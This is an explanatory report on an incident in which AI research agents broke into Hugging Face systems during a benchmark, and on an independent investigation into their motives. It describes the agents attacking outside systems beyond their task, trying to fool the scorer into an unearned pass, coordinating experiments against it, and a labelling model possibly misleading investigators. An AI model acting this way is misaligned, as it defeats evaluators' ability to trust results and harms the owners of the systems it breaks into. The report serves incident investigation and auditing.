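The obvious explanation for the break-in was that the model was trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. The software developer Simon Willison gave this explanation on 22 July, when little was public (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, also describes the agents as looking for solutions online and calls this reward hacking.

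In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The three researchers came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They could question OpenAI's researchers and request more data, but they could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report.

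Their best evidence is that the agents kept going when they could already get the right answer. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, and an agent that just wanted the right answer could have submitted it. They kept going because they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not built that check, so a generated flag would have earned full marks. The agents' behaviour is hard to explain without this false belief, which appears in their messages and reasoning.

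The agents' tasks support the same conclusion. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Many of the agents were confident that their task was impossible, so there was no legitimate solution to steal. In the day or so before the attack began, most of the activity on the board concerned ways to fool the evaluation.

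Wijk and colleagues also had AI models read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reasons each agent expressed. An agent could receive several labels.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer, its code or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
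| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack in the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Asked for each agent's primary motive, the models chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30.

The 60–30 split is the least certain part of the finding. Almost every agent expressed both motives, so the split depends on how the models ranked them, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. They add that an agent looking for records of other attempts may have been trying to learn about the scorer. The 100 agents all joined in the same hour and may not represent the other 600.

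GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the labelling, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often took the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of what determined an action, though these agents wrote openly about tricking the scorer and made little effort to hide their reasoning.

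The agents' messages, reasoning and actions all strongly support the conclusion that they wanted a pass they had not earned. The scorer was probably the main reason they attacked Hugging Face, though this is less certain. Investigators could have settled the matter by giving some agents the scorer's code and others the available solutions, then seeing which group lost interest in Hugging Face. Nobody could run that test on the main model because it had been deactivated.

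The right fix depends on which reading is correct. If the agents were seeking solutions, OpenAI could remove much of the incentive by blocking access to them. If they were seeking the scorer, hiding the solutions would do little to stop an agent with an impossible task. Removing such tasks, or rewarding agents for reporting them, would help more.

The agents seem to have pursued both their own score and the group's success. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others information about the scorer. Many of these agents believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag and had little to lose. Another agent prepared a similar experiment but cancelled it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own result too high. OpenAI suggests that the cooperation came from training in which models worked together using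 an official tool.

OpenAI looked for the origins of the behaviour in its training records, which the outside investigators had agreed not to cover. It found cases where models had earned reward for cheating. In one, an agent asked to recreate a hidden program obtained the original and copied it. Agents also probed systems outside their task more often as one of the training runs used to produce the main model progressed. This fits the view that training reinforced the behaviour, but it doesn't show which rewards caused it.

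OpenAI has announced tighter isolation of its research systems, more monitoring of models' reasoning, changes to training and a central process for handling incidents. In preliminary tests, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its coding product could cut the rate of such attacks to under 1% of the original. OpenAI is the only source for this figure. If the result holds up, the incident is stronger evidence of how these models behave under bare test conditions than of what customers would see.

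The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants later investigations to go further, by trying to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judging whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Where outsiders succeeded and where they needed records

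Ali and colleagues had the least access, as did Imana, but both got clear answers. They could choose the inputs, observe the result that mattered and repeat the trial as often as they could afford. They also asked what the system does to people, which an outsider can measure without knowing how the system works. Milli and colleagues were in a similar position, because users are the best source on what they value.

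With only the scores and its own medical records, a hospital could have discovered that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, but it might have blamed poor data or a badly trained model. Obermeyer and colleagues found the reason because they also knew that the software was trained to predict cost and could check the scores against cost. This let them propose changing what the software predicted while leaving the rest of it alone. They got this access from a customer, which suggests that an auditor turned away by a manufacturer could try the organisations that use its product.

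In the Hugging Face incident, outsiders could see the break-in but had almost no way to learn the motive. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did to its systems. OpenAI's records showed the agents' false belief about the scorer, which explains why agents with the right flags kept looking. From the public facts, it was sensible to guess that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and more evidence of the attack itself would probably have strengthened that guess.
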